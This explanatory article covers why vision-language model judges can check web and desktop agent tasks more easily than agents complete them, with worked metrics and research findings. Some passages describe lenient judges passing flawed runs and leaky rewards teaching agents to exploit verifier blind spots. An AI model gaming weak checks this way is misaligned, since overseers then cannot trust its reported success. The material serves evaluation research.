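# Generation-verification asymmetry in vision-language models: why judging task success can be easier than completing the task

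## What it means for checking to be easier than doing

Generation-verification asymmetry means that an AI model can often judge whether work is correct more reliably than it can produce correct work itself. In vision-language models, which handle pictures as well as text, the asymmetry appears in tasks that take many steps, such as buying something on a website or putting a block on a shelf. *Proposer-Agent-Evaluator (PAE)* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for training web agents that is built around this asymmetry. In its shopping example, models are good at confirming from a final screenshot that a product is in the cart, but worse at navigating the site to put it there.

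The generation-verification asymmetry is an observation about particular models and tasks. It depends heavily on what evidence the judge sees, and it disappears on some tasks.

### Agents, trajectories and verifiers

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text. For example, given a photograph of a street and the question "what colour is the car?", it outputs an answer. To turn a VLM into an agent, engineers put it in a loop. A program takes a screenshot of a browser and sends it to the model with the user's task and a request for the next action. The model outputs something like "click 14". The program performs the click, waits for the page to load, and repeats the process with a new screenshot.

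In Zhou and colleagues' setup, the program draws a number on every link, button and text box, so the model can name its target without working out coordinates. The model can click, type, scroll, wait, go back, jump to Google or submit an answer. An attempt ends when the model submits an answer or reaches the tenth step, though other agents run for much longer.

A trajectory is the full record of one attempt at a task. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a sequence that starts with the opening screenshot and then alternates between each action the agent takes and the screenshot that results. A verifier is anything that takes a goal and a trajectory and returns a verdict, in the simplest case 1 for success and 0 for failure. It need not be a model, and benchmarks often use a script that a person wrote for the specific task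 and that has access to the website's internal state. A VLM used as a verifier, usually called a judge, has only the information its designers give it.

Papers give their judges quite different evidence. Zhou and colleagues give theirs the last three screenshots and the agent's final answer. Rosset and colleagues compare two other well-known judges. WebVoyager's judge, from a benchmark of tasks on live websites, receives all the screenshots up to a limit and the final answer, but no list of actions. WebJudge receives the full list of actions and a few screenshots that a model has rated as relevant, but not the final answer, because the agent may have made it up.

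### The cheapest opaque phone case

Suppose the task is "add the cheapest opaque phone case to the cart". The example comes from Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Think in Two Steps*, a study of VLM judges on web, desktop and robot tasks. A careful agent would have to do roughly this:

1. Find the search box or the right category, and enter a query that returns phone cases rather than phones.
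2. Sort the results by price, lowest first. This usually means operating a dropdown menu, which is less trivial than it sounds: in one popular test environment, ordinary clicks on menu options did not register until Andrade and colleagues fixed the software, and agents could get stuck clicking forever.
3. Go down the list and skip the clear and translucent cases, going by small product photos.
4. Open the first opaque one and choose any options the shop insists on, such as a colour.
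5. Click "add to cart" and notice if the shop refused.
6. Stop, without adding anything else.

When a model has to put one opaque phone case in an online shopping cart, a mistake at almost any step leaves the wrong item in the cart, or none. Judging the result seems easier. The judge looks at a screenshot of the cart and checks that there is one item, that the item is a phone case, and that the case in the photo is opaque. It does not need information about where the search box was or how the menu worked.

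But the case also had to be the cheapest opaque one, and the cart page shows only the price of the case that the agent chose. If the agent sorted the list by price, an earlier screenshot may contain the evidence, and the judge has to find it and confirm that every item above the chosen one was see-through. If the agent never sorted the list, the evidence may not be in the trajectory, and the judge would then have to search the shop itself, repeating part of the agent's task. The user also did not specify how opaque the case had to be.

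VLM judges tend to accept flawed attempts, which Andrade and colleagues call agreement bias. In one of their examples, the agent had to buy the cheapest deodorant with the word "killer" on the packaging. It searched and added the first result to the cart. The judge accepted the run, and its assessment stated that the deodorant was the cheapest, though nothing in the run established that. In another run, the task was to buy the least expensive red blanket. A judge with extra instructions for that benchmark marked the run a success even though its assessment stated that the agent had never compared prices and that the agent's closing message was misleading. Even the benchmark's own script passed an agent that had bought the first search result for a canvas print.

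### Certificates, and why a screenshot is not one

The idea that checking can be easier than finding is much older than VLMs, and its exact form comes from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. Computational Complexity's blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) gives the example of a boss at Facebook who asks you to find 300 users who are all friends with one another. There are far too many groups of 300 to try them all, and nobody knows a significantly faster method. But if someone gives you a list of 300 names, you only have to look up each pair, and a computer can do all 44,850 lookups almost instantly.

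The list of names is a certificate, a short piece of evidence that a fixed procedure can check quickly. "Quickly" means in a number of steps that grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the problem. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has such a certificate. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a procedure can solve quickly without being given a certificate. Most researchers believe that some problems in NP lie outside P, which would mean that finding is harder than checking for those problems, but the question was still open in December 2026. Assumptions about how much harder finding is can also be wrong. Many results rested on the hypothesis that 3-SAT, a standard NP problem about logical formulas, takes exponential time. An algorithm from OpenAI refuted that hypothesis in October 2026, though it still takes longer than polynomial time (Computational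 Complexity, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, 2026).

A claim can have a short certificate even when its opposite has no known one. A list of 300 mutual friends proves that such a group exists, but no one knows of a comparably short proof, in general, that no such group exists. The phone case task has the same asymmetry. You can show that there is an opaque phone case in the cart by pointing at it, but "no other opaque case costs less" is a claim about everything else in the shop. One cheaper opaque case refutes it, so a failure can have a very short certificate. A success has one only if the agent leaves it behind, for instance by sorting the list by price where the judge can see it.

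Much of the rest of the comparison with complexity theory does not carry over to web agents. Finding the cheapest phone case is easy in the complexity theorist's sense, because a program with access to the shop's database, with each case labelled opaque or clear, could do it in one pass. Web agents fail because they misread pages, click the wrong thing or stop too early. So no proved or conjectured theorem about search implies that a VLM must be better at judging whether a shopping task succeeded than at completing it.

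In complexity theory, the checker is a procedure that never makes a mistake, whereas a VLM judge can misread images. Images also prove less than the certificate that such a procedure checks. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) notes that a run can look successful while the agent's edits remain unsaved. A screenshot of the edited text is evidence of what was on the screen, but confirming that the text was saved requires reading the file. The *VeriCUA* verifier does this where it has access to the machine. It also treats the agent's statement that the task is complete as a claim to check, and it can abstain when the evidence is too weak.

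Even a verifier that could see everything and read it perfectly would face some hard calls, unlike someone checking whether 300 people are all mutual friends. Rosset and colleagues define success by whether a reasonable user would consider the task done, and reasonable users can disagree. For example, an agent might book a restaurant table through a different site from the one the user named. Rosset and colleagues assume this is generally a success unless the user said otherwise.

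### Cheaper, more accurate, or useful

People use "generation-verification gap" to mean several things. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) sorts these uses by subject: factual gaps (recognising a capital city versus recalling it), computational gaps (as with NP problems) and aesthetic gaps (knowing good prose when you see it). It describes computational gaps as resting on problems where finding a solution is "provably harder" than checking one, which is too strong for NP problems while P versus NP is open. This sorting is helpful, but a different distinction matters more for agents. "Checking is easier" can mean that checking takes less computation, that the model makes fewer mistakes at it, or that the verdicts help the agent do better, and one of these can be true when another is false.

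A judge that reads one screenshot uses less compute than an agent that worked through thirty, but a judge that reads the whole trajectory needs more. When Andrade and colleagues had a plain VLM judge check a web agent's work each time the agent tried to stop, token use rose to 1.5 times that of the agent alone. Some of the increase probably comes from the extra steps an agent takes after a rejection. A verifier that inspects files and databases uses even more compute.

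There is good reason to think a model can also be more accurate at judging answers than at producing them. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) proves that a language model can learn to score right answers above wrong ones while its probability of producing a right answer grows by no more than a constant factor. If that probability starts close to zero, it can stay close to zero. The paper also includes an experiment with Hamiltonian cycles, which are round trips through a network that visit every node exactly once. They are a classic example of something that is easy to check but hard to find.

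*Hard2Verify* (2025) compares the share of steps that three models got right when solving hard mathematics problems with the share that the same models later judged correctly. All three did better at judging, with exceptions on only a few problems. Such comparisons need care because a verdict has only two possible values. If 30% of the steps are right, a judge that rejects every step agrees with the human annotators 70% of the time. The difficulty of judging also depends on how plausible the wrong answers are. Davidson and colleagues point out that "Banana" is much easier to reject as the capital of France than "London". A failed shopping task tends to end with a similarly plausible wrong item in the cart.

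A judge also has to be useful, and accuracy doesn't guarantee that. If an agent succeeds in 90 of 100 attempts, a judge that accepts everything is right 90% of the time but filters out no failures. If another agent succeeds in only 10 of 100 attempts, a judge that accepts 5 of those successes and 5 of the 90 failures is also right 90% of the time. But half of the attempts it accepts are successes, compared with a tenth of all attempts. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) calls this improvement verifier gain. It is one way to measure the generation-verification gap in the practical sense of how much a model's verdicts can improve on unfiltered attempts, its own or another model's.

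Andrade and colleagues' experiment with a web agent shows that an accurate judge can still be of little use as a supervisor. The plain judge recognised about 90% of the agent's successes when it graded finished runs. As a supervisor, it raised the agent's success rate only from 45% to 46%, because it approved too many of the failures, which are the only runs a supervisor can improve. A modified judge, which first had to write down what a good run would look like, raised the rate to 54%. Mistakes are also harder to undo in shopping than in mathematics, because an agent that has already paid for the wrong case cannot simply try again.

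### Who judges whom

It also matters which model does the judging. A model can judge its own attempt in the same session, with everything it saw and wrote still in its context. In a sense, every web agent already does this, since deciding to stop means judging that the work is finished. The judge can also be a fresh copy of the model, with the same weights but no memory of the attempt, or a different model.

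*Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that models tend to rate an output more favourably when the conversation presents it as their own, though the effect varies a lot between models. This gives some reason to expect a fresh copy of a model to judge work less leniently than the copy that produced it. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested this more directly by planting 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text and having models look for them. Reviewers in a fresh session scored 28.6% on F1, a measure that rewards finding errors and penalises false alarms, against 27.1% for reviewers in the original session, a difference that was not statistically significant. The study is weak evidence because it is small and its sole author had to discard one same-session run whose records were of doubtful origin.

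The case for using a different model is stronger. Lu and colleagues tested 37 language models on nine sets of text problems and found the smallest gains when a model judged its own solutions, and generally the largest when judge and solver came from different model families. In their self-verification tests, the judge was a fresh copy of the solver that received only the problem and the answer, so a model's tendency to remember and defend its work can't be the only problem. A fresh copy also has the same blind spots. If a VLM mistakes a frosted case for an opaque one while shopping, a second copy looking at the same photo will quite likely do the same.

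*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports a similar result. On all seven benchmarks, agreement among several models picked better answers than a single model judging its own candidates. This doesn't establish the paper's conclusion that a model "cannot adjudicate its own candidates", because the panel was larger than the single judge as well as more diverse. Song's comparison has a similar confound. One review by a fresh copy plus one by a different model caught 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two fresh copies, but the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model. Some of the benefit may therefore come from having a better reviewer rather than a different one.

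All of these comparisons used text. Andrade and colleagues found that judges given screenshots also accepted flawed runs, even when the judge was stronger than the agent or came from a different model family. A judge from another family may not share the agent's blind spots, but it can still be too lenient.

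## How the gap is measured

Subtracting an agent's success rate from a judge's accuracy does not properly measure the generation-verification gap, because the two scores have different baselines. Suppose an agent completes 22% of its desktop tasks, and a VLM that judges the same runs is right 68% of the time. The difference is 46 percentage points. An agent that does nothing would score close to zero, but a judge that always answers "failure" would be right 78% of the time, ten points more than the VLM judge.

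The VLM judge is still useful, and a few standard measures show why.

### One judge, a hundred runs

The rates in this example come from Andrade and colleagues' tests on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks. Of every 100 runs, 22 succeeded. The judge accepted 97% of the successes and rejected 60% of the failures, which gives these counts:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
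| Run succeeded | 21.3 true positives (TP) | 0.7 false negatives (FN) | 22 |
| Run failed | 31.2 false positives (FP) | 46.8 true negatives (TN) | 78 |
| Total | 52.5 | 47.5 | 100 |

All the usual measures follow from the four cells:

- **True positive rate (TPR)** = TP / (TP + FN) = 21.3 / 22 = 0.97. Other names for it are recall and sensitivity.
- **True negative rate (TNR)** = TN / (TN + FP) = 46.8 / 78 = 0.60. Another name is specificity, and the false positive rate is 1 − TNR, here 0.40.
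- **Accuracy** = (TP + TN) / all runs = 68%.
- **Precision** = TP / (TP + FP) = 21.3 / 52.5 = 41%. This is the share of accepted runs that really succeeded.
- **Balanced accuracy** = (TPR + TNR) / 2 = 78.5%.
- **Youden's index** = TPR + TNR − 1 = 0.57. It runs from −1 to 1, and random verdicts score 0.
- **Cohen's kappa** = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = 0.38.

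In the last formula, chance agreement is how often the verdicts would match the truth if the judge accepted the same 52.5% of runs but picked them at random. That is 0.22 × 0.525 + 0.78 × 0.475, or about 0.49. The observed agreement is the accuracy, 0.68.

A judge that always outputs "failure" has a true positive rate of 0 and a true negative rate of 1. Its balanced accuracy is therefore 50%, and its kappa and Youden's index are both 0.

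Keeping only the runs that the VLM judge accepts raises the share of successes from 22% to 41%, because the judge rejects 47 failures and less than one success. A judge that gave every run the same verdict could not raise the share. Most of the accepted runs are still failures, so they are not a clean set of good examples.

There is a simple formula for the improvement. If *s* is the agent's success rate and *a* is the share of runs that the judge accepts, then

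precision − *s* = Youden's index × *s*(1 − *s*) / *a*.

In this example, filtering raises the success share by 0.57 × 0.22 × 0.78 / 0.525, or about 19 percentage points. The formula doesn't include accuracy. Filtering helps whenever Youden's index is above zero and the agent sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails.

### Which number for which job

Accuracy, precision and kappa all change when the agent changes, even if the judge's TPR and TNR stay the same. With four agents of different strength, the judge from the example would score as follows:

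| Agent's success rate | Accuracy of the best constant verdict | Judge's accuracy | Judge's precision | Judge's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 62% | 11% | 0.12 |
| 22% | 78% | 68% | 41% | 0.38 |
| 47% | 53% | 77% | 68% | 0.56 |
| 80% | 80% | 90% | 91% | 0.64 |

Balanced accuracy is 78.5% and Youden's index is 0.57 in every row. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend choosing judges by these two measures, which always rank judges in the same order. Their main argument is about comparing models. If two agents truly succeed 22% and 32% of the time, the judge accepts 52.5% and 58.2% of their runs, respectively. The true difference of 10 points is multiplied by Youden's index and shrinks to 5.7.

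Collot and colleagues also simulated 100,000 choices among three judges with random error rates. The judge with the highest balanced accuracy was the best at ranking models 75% of the time, compared with 68% for the judge with the highest accuracy and 62% for the judge with the highest F1. The simulation drew the error rates uniformly between 0 and 1, so many of the judges were worse than chance. The advantage of balanced accuracy could be quite different among judges that people would seriously consider using.

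For filtering training examples, a stricter judge can be more useful even if its Youden's index is lower. A judge that accepts only half of the successes but rejects 95% of the failures has an index of 0.45, compared with 0.57 for the more lenient judge. Yet 74% of the runs it accepts from the agent with a 22% success rate are successes. The strict judge is therefore the better choice for filtering if losing half of the successes is acceptable, while the lenient judge is better for comparing two agents. Precision is a suitable measure for filtering, but it is hard to interpret without the agent's success rate.

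Youden's index also matters for training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task several times, a verifier scores the attempts, and an update makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analysed a simplified mathematical model of this process with a verifier that makes mistakes. When the index is above zero, wrong answers disappear and the verifier's mistakes only slow learning. At zero the model doesn't learn, and below zero wrong answers replace correct ones. They then trained a small language model to write Python with artificially corrupted rewards, and the change from learning to unlearning came at zero, as predicted.

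That is encouraging for a judge with an index of 0.57, but the result depends on an assumption. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of work on such errors in text and code rather than screenshots, the training signal is scaled by exactly Youden's index if errors depend only on whether the answer is right. Real errors also cluster on particular tasks. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied training on code with tests that let some bugs through. The averages looked harmless, yet almost half of the undeserved reward in one run went to real bugs, mostly on tasks that could have been identified in advance. Similarly, a web judge that accepts every unchecked claim to have found the cheapest item could have a respectable average index and still teach an agent never to compare prices.

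Benchmarks raise another problem. The judge in the example accepts 52.5% of the runs when only 22% succeeded, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) notes that people commonly report the accepted share as if it were the success rate. If the TPR and TNR are known, a formula from epidemiology removes the distortion. As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it,

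success rate = (accepted share + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1).

With the example's figures, this is (0.525 + 0.60 − 1) / 0.57, which gives back 22%. But the denominator is Youden's index, which is small for a weak judge, so dividing by it magnifies any error in the other numbers. Measuring the TNR as 0.65 instead of 0.60 would raise the corrected success rate to 28%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the bias can become severe when the index is small, particularly when evaluators use one set of error rates for several models.

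### The gap as an improvement

*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines the generation-verification gap as the improvement from reweighting answers by a verifier's verdicts.

Let *f* be the model that generates answers and *g* the model that verifies them. For a task *x*, the generator produces an answer *y* with probability *f*(*y* | *x*). The answer has a true quality *u*(*x*, *y*), for instance 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and *J*(*f*) is the expected quality over tasks and answers. The verifier doesn't have access to *u*. It gives its own score, *û*<sub>g</sub>(*x*, *y*), and a function *w* turns that score into a weight. Reweighting the generator's answers gives a new distribution:

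*f*[*w*(*û*<sub>g</sub>)](*y* | *x*) ∝ *f*(*y* | *x*) · *w*(*û*<sub>g</sub>(*x*, *y*))

The gap is the expected quality after reweighting minus the expected quality before:

gap(*f*, *g*) = *J*(*f*[*w*(*û*<sub>g</sub>)]) − *J*(*f*)

If *w* is 1 for accepted answers and 0 for rejected ones, reweighting means discarding the rejects. When *f* and *g* are the same model, the formula measures how much the model could improve by filtering its own answers.

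A generator that is already right 99% of the time can't have a gap of more than one point, however good the verifier is. Song and colleagues therefore also define a relative gap, which divides each task's improvement by the room for improvement on that task. With *U*<sub>max</sub> as the highest possible quality,

gap<sub>rel</sub>(*f*, *g*) = E<sub>x</sub>[ (E<sub>y∼f[w(û_g)](·|x)</sub>[*u*(*x*, *y*)] − E<sub>y∼f(·|x)</sub>[*u*(*x*, *y*)]) / (*U*<sub>max</sub> − E<sub>y∼f(·|x)</sub>[*u*(*x*, *y*)]) ].

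If the 100 runs in the example were all attempts at one task, the gap would be about 19 points and the relative gap 19/78, or 24%.

But the runs were attempts at different tasks, whereas Song and colleagues' definition reweights the answers to each task separately and then averages over tasks. Suppose the agent always succeeds at 22 of the tasks and always fails at the other 78. Filtering the pooled runs still lifts the success share from 22% to 41%, because it removes a larger share of the runs on tasks the agent always fails. On any single task, though, every run has the same outcome, so filtering can't change the success rate and the gap is zero. The pooled figure therefore shows that the verdicts help identify which runs to keep, but testing whether they would help the agent do better on a given task requires running that task several times.

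Song and colleagues did this with text. They sampled 128 answers to each question and had the model verify each answer once. They used language models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families that had not yet been fine-tuned to act as assistants. On two sets of mathematics problems, the relative gap grew steadily with the computation used to train the model, at least when the model reasoned in writing before giving a score. Song and colleagues conjecture that the relative gap grows in proportion to the logarithm of that computation. The absolute gap showed no such trend. The smallest models mostly had no gap, or a negative one, although they got some of the problems right.

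When the verifier and the generator were varied separately, the gap grew with a larger verifier and shrank with a larger generator, whose mistakes were harder to spot. None of these models processed images or operated a computer, so the results are a reason to look for similar trends in web agents but are not evidence that such trends exist.

The size of the gap depended on the task in ways that complexity theory wouldn't predict. Sudoku is a standard example of a puzzle that is harder to solve than to check, and Song and colleagues tested models on 288 small ones. Qwen-2's 7-billion-parameter model solved 2% and gained nothing from filtering its answers with its own checks. The 72-billion-parameter model solved 9%, and the same filtering added 17 points. On trivia questions from the Natural Questions dataset, the gap stayed below one point at every model size, even for a model that answered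 41% of the questions correctly.

Another reason to measure the gap directly is that a model's improvement after training on its own filtered answers can overstate it. Two of the models improved by more than the gap after one round of training, because they had also learned to put their answers in the required format. The gap itself fell almost to zero within two or three rounds.

A model's measured gap varies with how the request for a verdict is worded and how strict the filter is. For the largest Qwen-2 model, three ways of asking gave gaps of 2.1 to 2.5 points, and keeping only the answers that passed all three gave a gap of 3.7. The definition also compares filtered answers with the average answer, which majority voting over the same samples often beats.

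### Facts, computations and taste

Davidson and colleagues divide gaps into factual, computational and aesthetic ones, and the type affects how a gap can be measured. Researchers can score factual answers objectively and trace the model's ability to particular training data. They can score computational answers just as objectively, but the model's ability on these problems seems to draw on a large and scattered set of training examples. Aesthetic judgments cannot be scored objectively, so there may be no agreed value of *u* to put into Song and colleagues' formula.

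Computer tasks don't fit neatly into any one of the three. In the task of buying the cheapest opaque phone case, comparing prices is a small computation, knowing that frosted plastic lets light through requires factual knowledge, and deciding how opaque the case must be is closer to a matter of taste. A single TPR and TNR for a set of such tasks averages over all three kinds of judgment.

Davidson and colleagues subtract the accuracy of the constant verdict from the verifier's accuracy. For the desktop judge, this gives 68 − 78 = −10, which would make a useful filter look harmful. They avoid this in their experiments by weighting true and false statements equally. The constant verdict then scores 50%, and the difference is exactly half of Youden's index.

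They also propose a version for models that check their own answers, though their main results don't use it. It subtracts the model's accuracy at generating from its accuracy at verifying. With one answer per question, this is the same as subtracting the task success rate from the judge's accuracy. It gives the desktop judge a gap of 46 points, but would give a judge that always answers "failure" a gap of 56.

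Davidson and colleagues trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and tested them as training went on. The models could recognise a fact before they could state it, and with enough training most of them could do both. GPT-5.4 showed a similar gap with real facts. When asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, it was right half the time, but it accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of wrong ones.

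This seems to conflict with the near-zero gap that Song and colleagues found on trivia. The models and prompts differed, and so did the source of the wrong answers. Davidson and colleagues supplied them, whereas Song and colleagues' models had to reject their own. A model assigns a fair amount of probability to the answers it generates, so its own wrong answers are probably harder for it to reject.

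### Errors in the reference labels

Every formula so far requires knowing which runs succeeded. Scripts or human annotators usually provide this information, and both make mistakes.

VisualWebArena is a benchmark of 910 tasks on simulated shopping, classified-ad and forum sites, each with its own scripted checker. Andrade and colleagues compared the original scripts with the labels that human experts gave to web-agent runs in AgentRewardBench. The scripts accepted only 58% of the runs that the experts considered successes and rejected 96% of the failures, which gives a Youden's index of 0.54. The VLM judge in the example scored slightly higher, but on different tasks and with different agents.

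Some bugs were mundane, such as mishandled punctuation and time zones. Other scripts checked for something that wasn't in the task instructions. In one kind of task, the instructions were to change a detail of a listing, but the script also required the agent to submit the change. In another, the agent had to open a page with a picture of a certain object. The script ran an image classifier on every picture on the page, including small unrelated thumbnails, and passed the agent if any of them matched. Some tasks had no valid target, and an agent could pass them by doing nothing.

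Such errors distort the measured quality of a judge. The published rates imply that the experts judged about 29% of the runs in this comparison to be successes. A judge that agreed with the experts on every run would appear to accept 15% of the failures if it were scored against the original scripts, and all of those "false positives" would be the scripts' mistakes. Andrade and colleagues repaired the scripts, in some cases by adding the missing requirement to the task, and the repaired scripts accepted 92% of the successes and no failures.

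The human labels are also open to dispute. Rosset and colleagues had an expert re-examine 30 runs that AgentRewardBench's annotators had marked as successes, and the expert considered 8 of them failures. In one, the task was to find the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, and the agent had picked a screenshot from a phone. They call this a false positive rate of 27%, but because they sampled only runs labelled as successes, the figure is one minus precision, the share of success labels that the expert rejected. Part of the disagreement may come from different guidelines about what counts as success. Either way, a script that matches these annotators' labels almost perfectly reproduces their standard, including its errors.

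In a separate exercise, Rosset and colleagues hired annotators to grade 106 web runs, with at least two people for each run. The annotators disagreed about the outcome of 22 runs, a kappa of 0.57. They then saw an automated verifier's verdict and reasoning and could revise their own verdicts. They changed about 17% of them, nearly all from success to failure. One annotator had approved a search for the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 because the agent had set all the right filters. The verifier's output identified a cheaper car visible in the results.

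In that case the verifier was right and the human had missed something. But people also defer to confident explanations, so labels collected after annotators have seen a verifier's reasoning are a poor test of that verifier. Even the labels collected before annotators saw the reasoning were not fully independent, because the annotators used criteria the verifier had written.

In the same exercise, kappa fell even though the annotators agreed more often. After they had seen the verifier's reasoning, they disagreed about 18 runs instead of 22, but their kappa dropped from 0.57 to 0.53, probably because successes had become rarer and more of the agreement therefore counted as chance. Collot and colleagues object to kappa partly for this reason, and partly because it measures consistency between raters, not correctness. The second objection is weaker for web agents, where the reference label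 is often one person's opinion. Kappa is still useful for comparing how well a verifier agrees with people and how well people agree with each other.

Even with perfect labels, failures that are easy to detect would remain a problem. Some AgentRewardBench runs contain long loops of repeated actions or end on a "page not found" error caused by the software. Annotators marked 94% of the 707 runs that exceeded their step limit as failures, so a rule that counts steps would catch those failures without using screenshots.

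Andrade and colleagues found the same effect on OSWorld when they averaged the results of three VLM judges. Among runs of at most ten steps, the agent succeeded 54% of the time and the judges rejected only 41% of the failures. Among runs of more than thirty steps, it succeeded 2% of the time and the judges rejected 89% of the failures. In these long runs, the agent had often strayed from the task, opening irrelevant programs or deleting files. They made up 42% of the total and raised the overall TNR to 70%.

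A judge's true negative rate (TNR), the share of failures it correctly rejects, depends on the agent being judged, even though the formula for TNR doesn't include the agent's success rate. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge on VisualWebArena, the TNR was 63% for an agent built on the older Gemini 2.0 Flash and 47% for a stronger agent built on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Self-judging can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini 2.0 Flash also rejected a smaller share of the stronger agent's failures (28%) than of a weaker GPT-4o agent's (42%).

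This can make the correction for benchmark scores inaccurate. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepts about 70% of the stronger agent's runs. Correcting that figure with the TPR and TNR measured on the weaker Gemini agent gives a success rate of 71%, but the true rate is 47%.

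## Why a finished result can be easier to judge than to produce

An agent has far more chances to go wrong than a judge does. Suppose a task takes *N* steps, the agent must get every one right, and each step succeeds with probability *p* regardless of what happened before. The chance of a perfect run is then *p*<sup>N</sup>:

| Reliability per step | Steps | Chance of a perfect run |
|---|---|---|
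| 95% | 10 | 60% |
| 95% | 30 | 21% |
| 99% | 30 | 74% |
| 99% | 318 | 4% |

Agents take about 30 steps per task on OSWorld. On its successor, *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) by the research group XLANG Lab, Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 tool calls on tasks that take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. An agent would need to get each step right 99.8% of the time to have an even chance of finishing a run of that length without a mistake. A judge that looks only at the final screenshot and answers one question doesn't have errors that compound across steps.

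### How far errors really compound

The formula assumes that every step is necessary, that the agent can't repair a mistake, and that success at one step doesn't affect the chance of success at the next. None of these assumptions is quite true of real agents.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) treats the formula as a baseline and uses a simple model to show how recovery changes the result. A clean run has a 3% chance per step of picking up an error, and a run with an error has a 5% chance per step of failing irreversibly. Without recovery, only about 10% of runs avoid irreversible failure for 100 steps. If a run with an error also has a 25% chance per step of becoming clean again, about 60% avoid it, even though the agent makes mistakes at the same rate. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that an agent's ability to notice and fix mistakes can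 matter as much as its error rate.

Dependence between steps can also raise the success rate. For example, an agent might never fail a step on half of all websites and get 90% of steps right on the other half. Its average reliability is 95% per step, which would give a 21% success rate over 30 steps if errors were independent. Its actual success rate is 52%, because its errors are concentrated on websites where it would probably fail anyway.

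In *APIFlow-Bench*, Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) found a gap of this kind in chains of up to 20 subtasks, which agents completed by calling web services rather than by looking at screens. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the subtasks when it attempted them separately. If successes on the subtasks were independent, it would pass 35% of the 20-subtask chains, but it passed 72.7%. Part of the difference comes from the grading, which covered only the last subtask and the earlier ones that the result depended on, so an agent could pass a chain without passing every subtask. The median successful run, excluding chains that no model could pass, made only 14 calls. Wan and colleagues attribute the rest of the difference to correlation, since a model that copes with the start of a chain tends to cope with the end, but they didn't separate the two effects.

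Dependence between attempts can also make success less likely. Wang and colleagues cite a coding agent whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall, but only 57.2% after a failed edit. Harder tasks probably explain some of that drop.

Desktop agents seem to be bad at recovering from their mistakes. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 619 failed runs by six models, found the decisive mistake in each, and put the same model back into the run at various points after it. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 rescued 22% and 24% of these runs, and the other four models between 0.4% and 12%. The test is harsh because it includes only mistakes that the model had already failed to fix once. The rates were low because most of the mistakes produced no error message, and these went unnoticed for a median of 17 steps. No model recovered when the screenshot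 with the original mistake was no longer in its input.

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) similarly concludes that long tasks fail more because agents can't see their mistakes than because they make them often. This gives a judge a somewhat different advantage from the one in the table. The judge still has to notice the mistake that the agent missed, but it doesn't have to avoid 30 separate mistakes itself.

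### Skills that only the agent needs

To put a phone case in a cart, an agent has to press the right button, use a menu it may never have seen, and choose which of several links to follow, all before it can see the results. For example, if the delivery settings might be behind either a gear icon or the user's name, the agent must guess, whereas the judge can look at the page that opened.

Exact clicking is the most obvious of these skills, but misclicks explain only a small part of the failures. In Hu and colleagues' collection, low-level execution errors such as misclicks were the root cause of 19% of failures. These errors were about half as common in the test cases from the strongest commercial models as in those from open-weight models. In *OSWorld 2.0*, agents similarly handled individual actions well but forgot constraints, missed information that arrived during the task, and guessed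 when they should have asked the user.

Among the remaining root causes in Hu and colleagues' data, perception errors made up 36% of all failures, termination errors, such as stopping too early, 24%, and planning errors 21%. Planning errors mostly affect the agent rather than the judge. But a VLM that misreads a price while shopping can misread it again while judging, and an agent that stops too early has in effect misjudged its own work. Perception and termination errors, which a judge could repeat, therefore accounted for more than half of the failures.

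### One picture and a pointed question

The final state of a task often shows the evidence in one place. For example, after an agent has spent thirty steps searching, scrolling and going back on a shopping site, the cart page shows what it has added. The judge can ignore any mistakes that the agent reversed.

This is why Zhou and colleagues had their judge give a single verdict on the outcome, which they considered the easiest thing to evaluate. Verdicts on individual steps were too noisy because even the best VLMs sometimes described things that weren't there. Scripted checks needed access to the website's internal state.

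The final page can leave out information needed to judge the result. In one *OSWorld 2.0* task, an agent submitting an expense claim must find the right amount among messy receipts, trace the order through emails and bank records, and respond to a new email that changes the task halfway through. The submitted form shows the amount, but a judge that sees only the form can't tell whether it is right.

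A judge who sees the full trajectory has more information than an agent partway through the task. Wang and colleagues had the AI model Claude read the complete logs of 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In 72% of them, the log contained evidence against the crucial error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent had acted on it. Such evidence is easier to find when reading the finished log than when doing the task. However, Claude had been told that the runs had failed, which also makes errors easier to find.

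The question given to a judge also narrows the search. "Is the phone case in the cart opaque?" specifies an object, a place and a property, while an agent on the shop's home page starts with much less guidance. This resembles the difference between recognising a fact and recalling it. Davidson and colleagues relate that difference to statistical learning theory, where learning the boundary between two classes is generally easier than learning the full distribution of inputs and outputs. Similarly, a judge only has to distinguish acceptable carts from unacceptable ones, not produce an acceptable cart.

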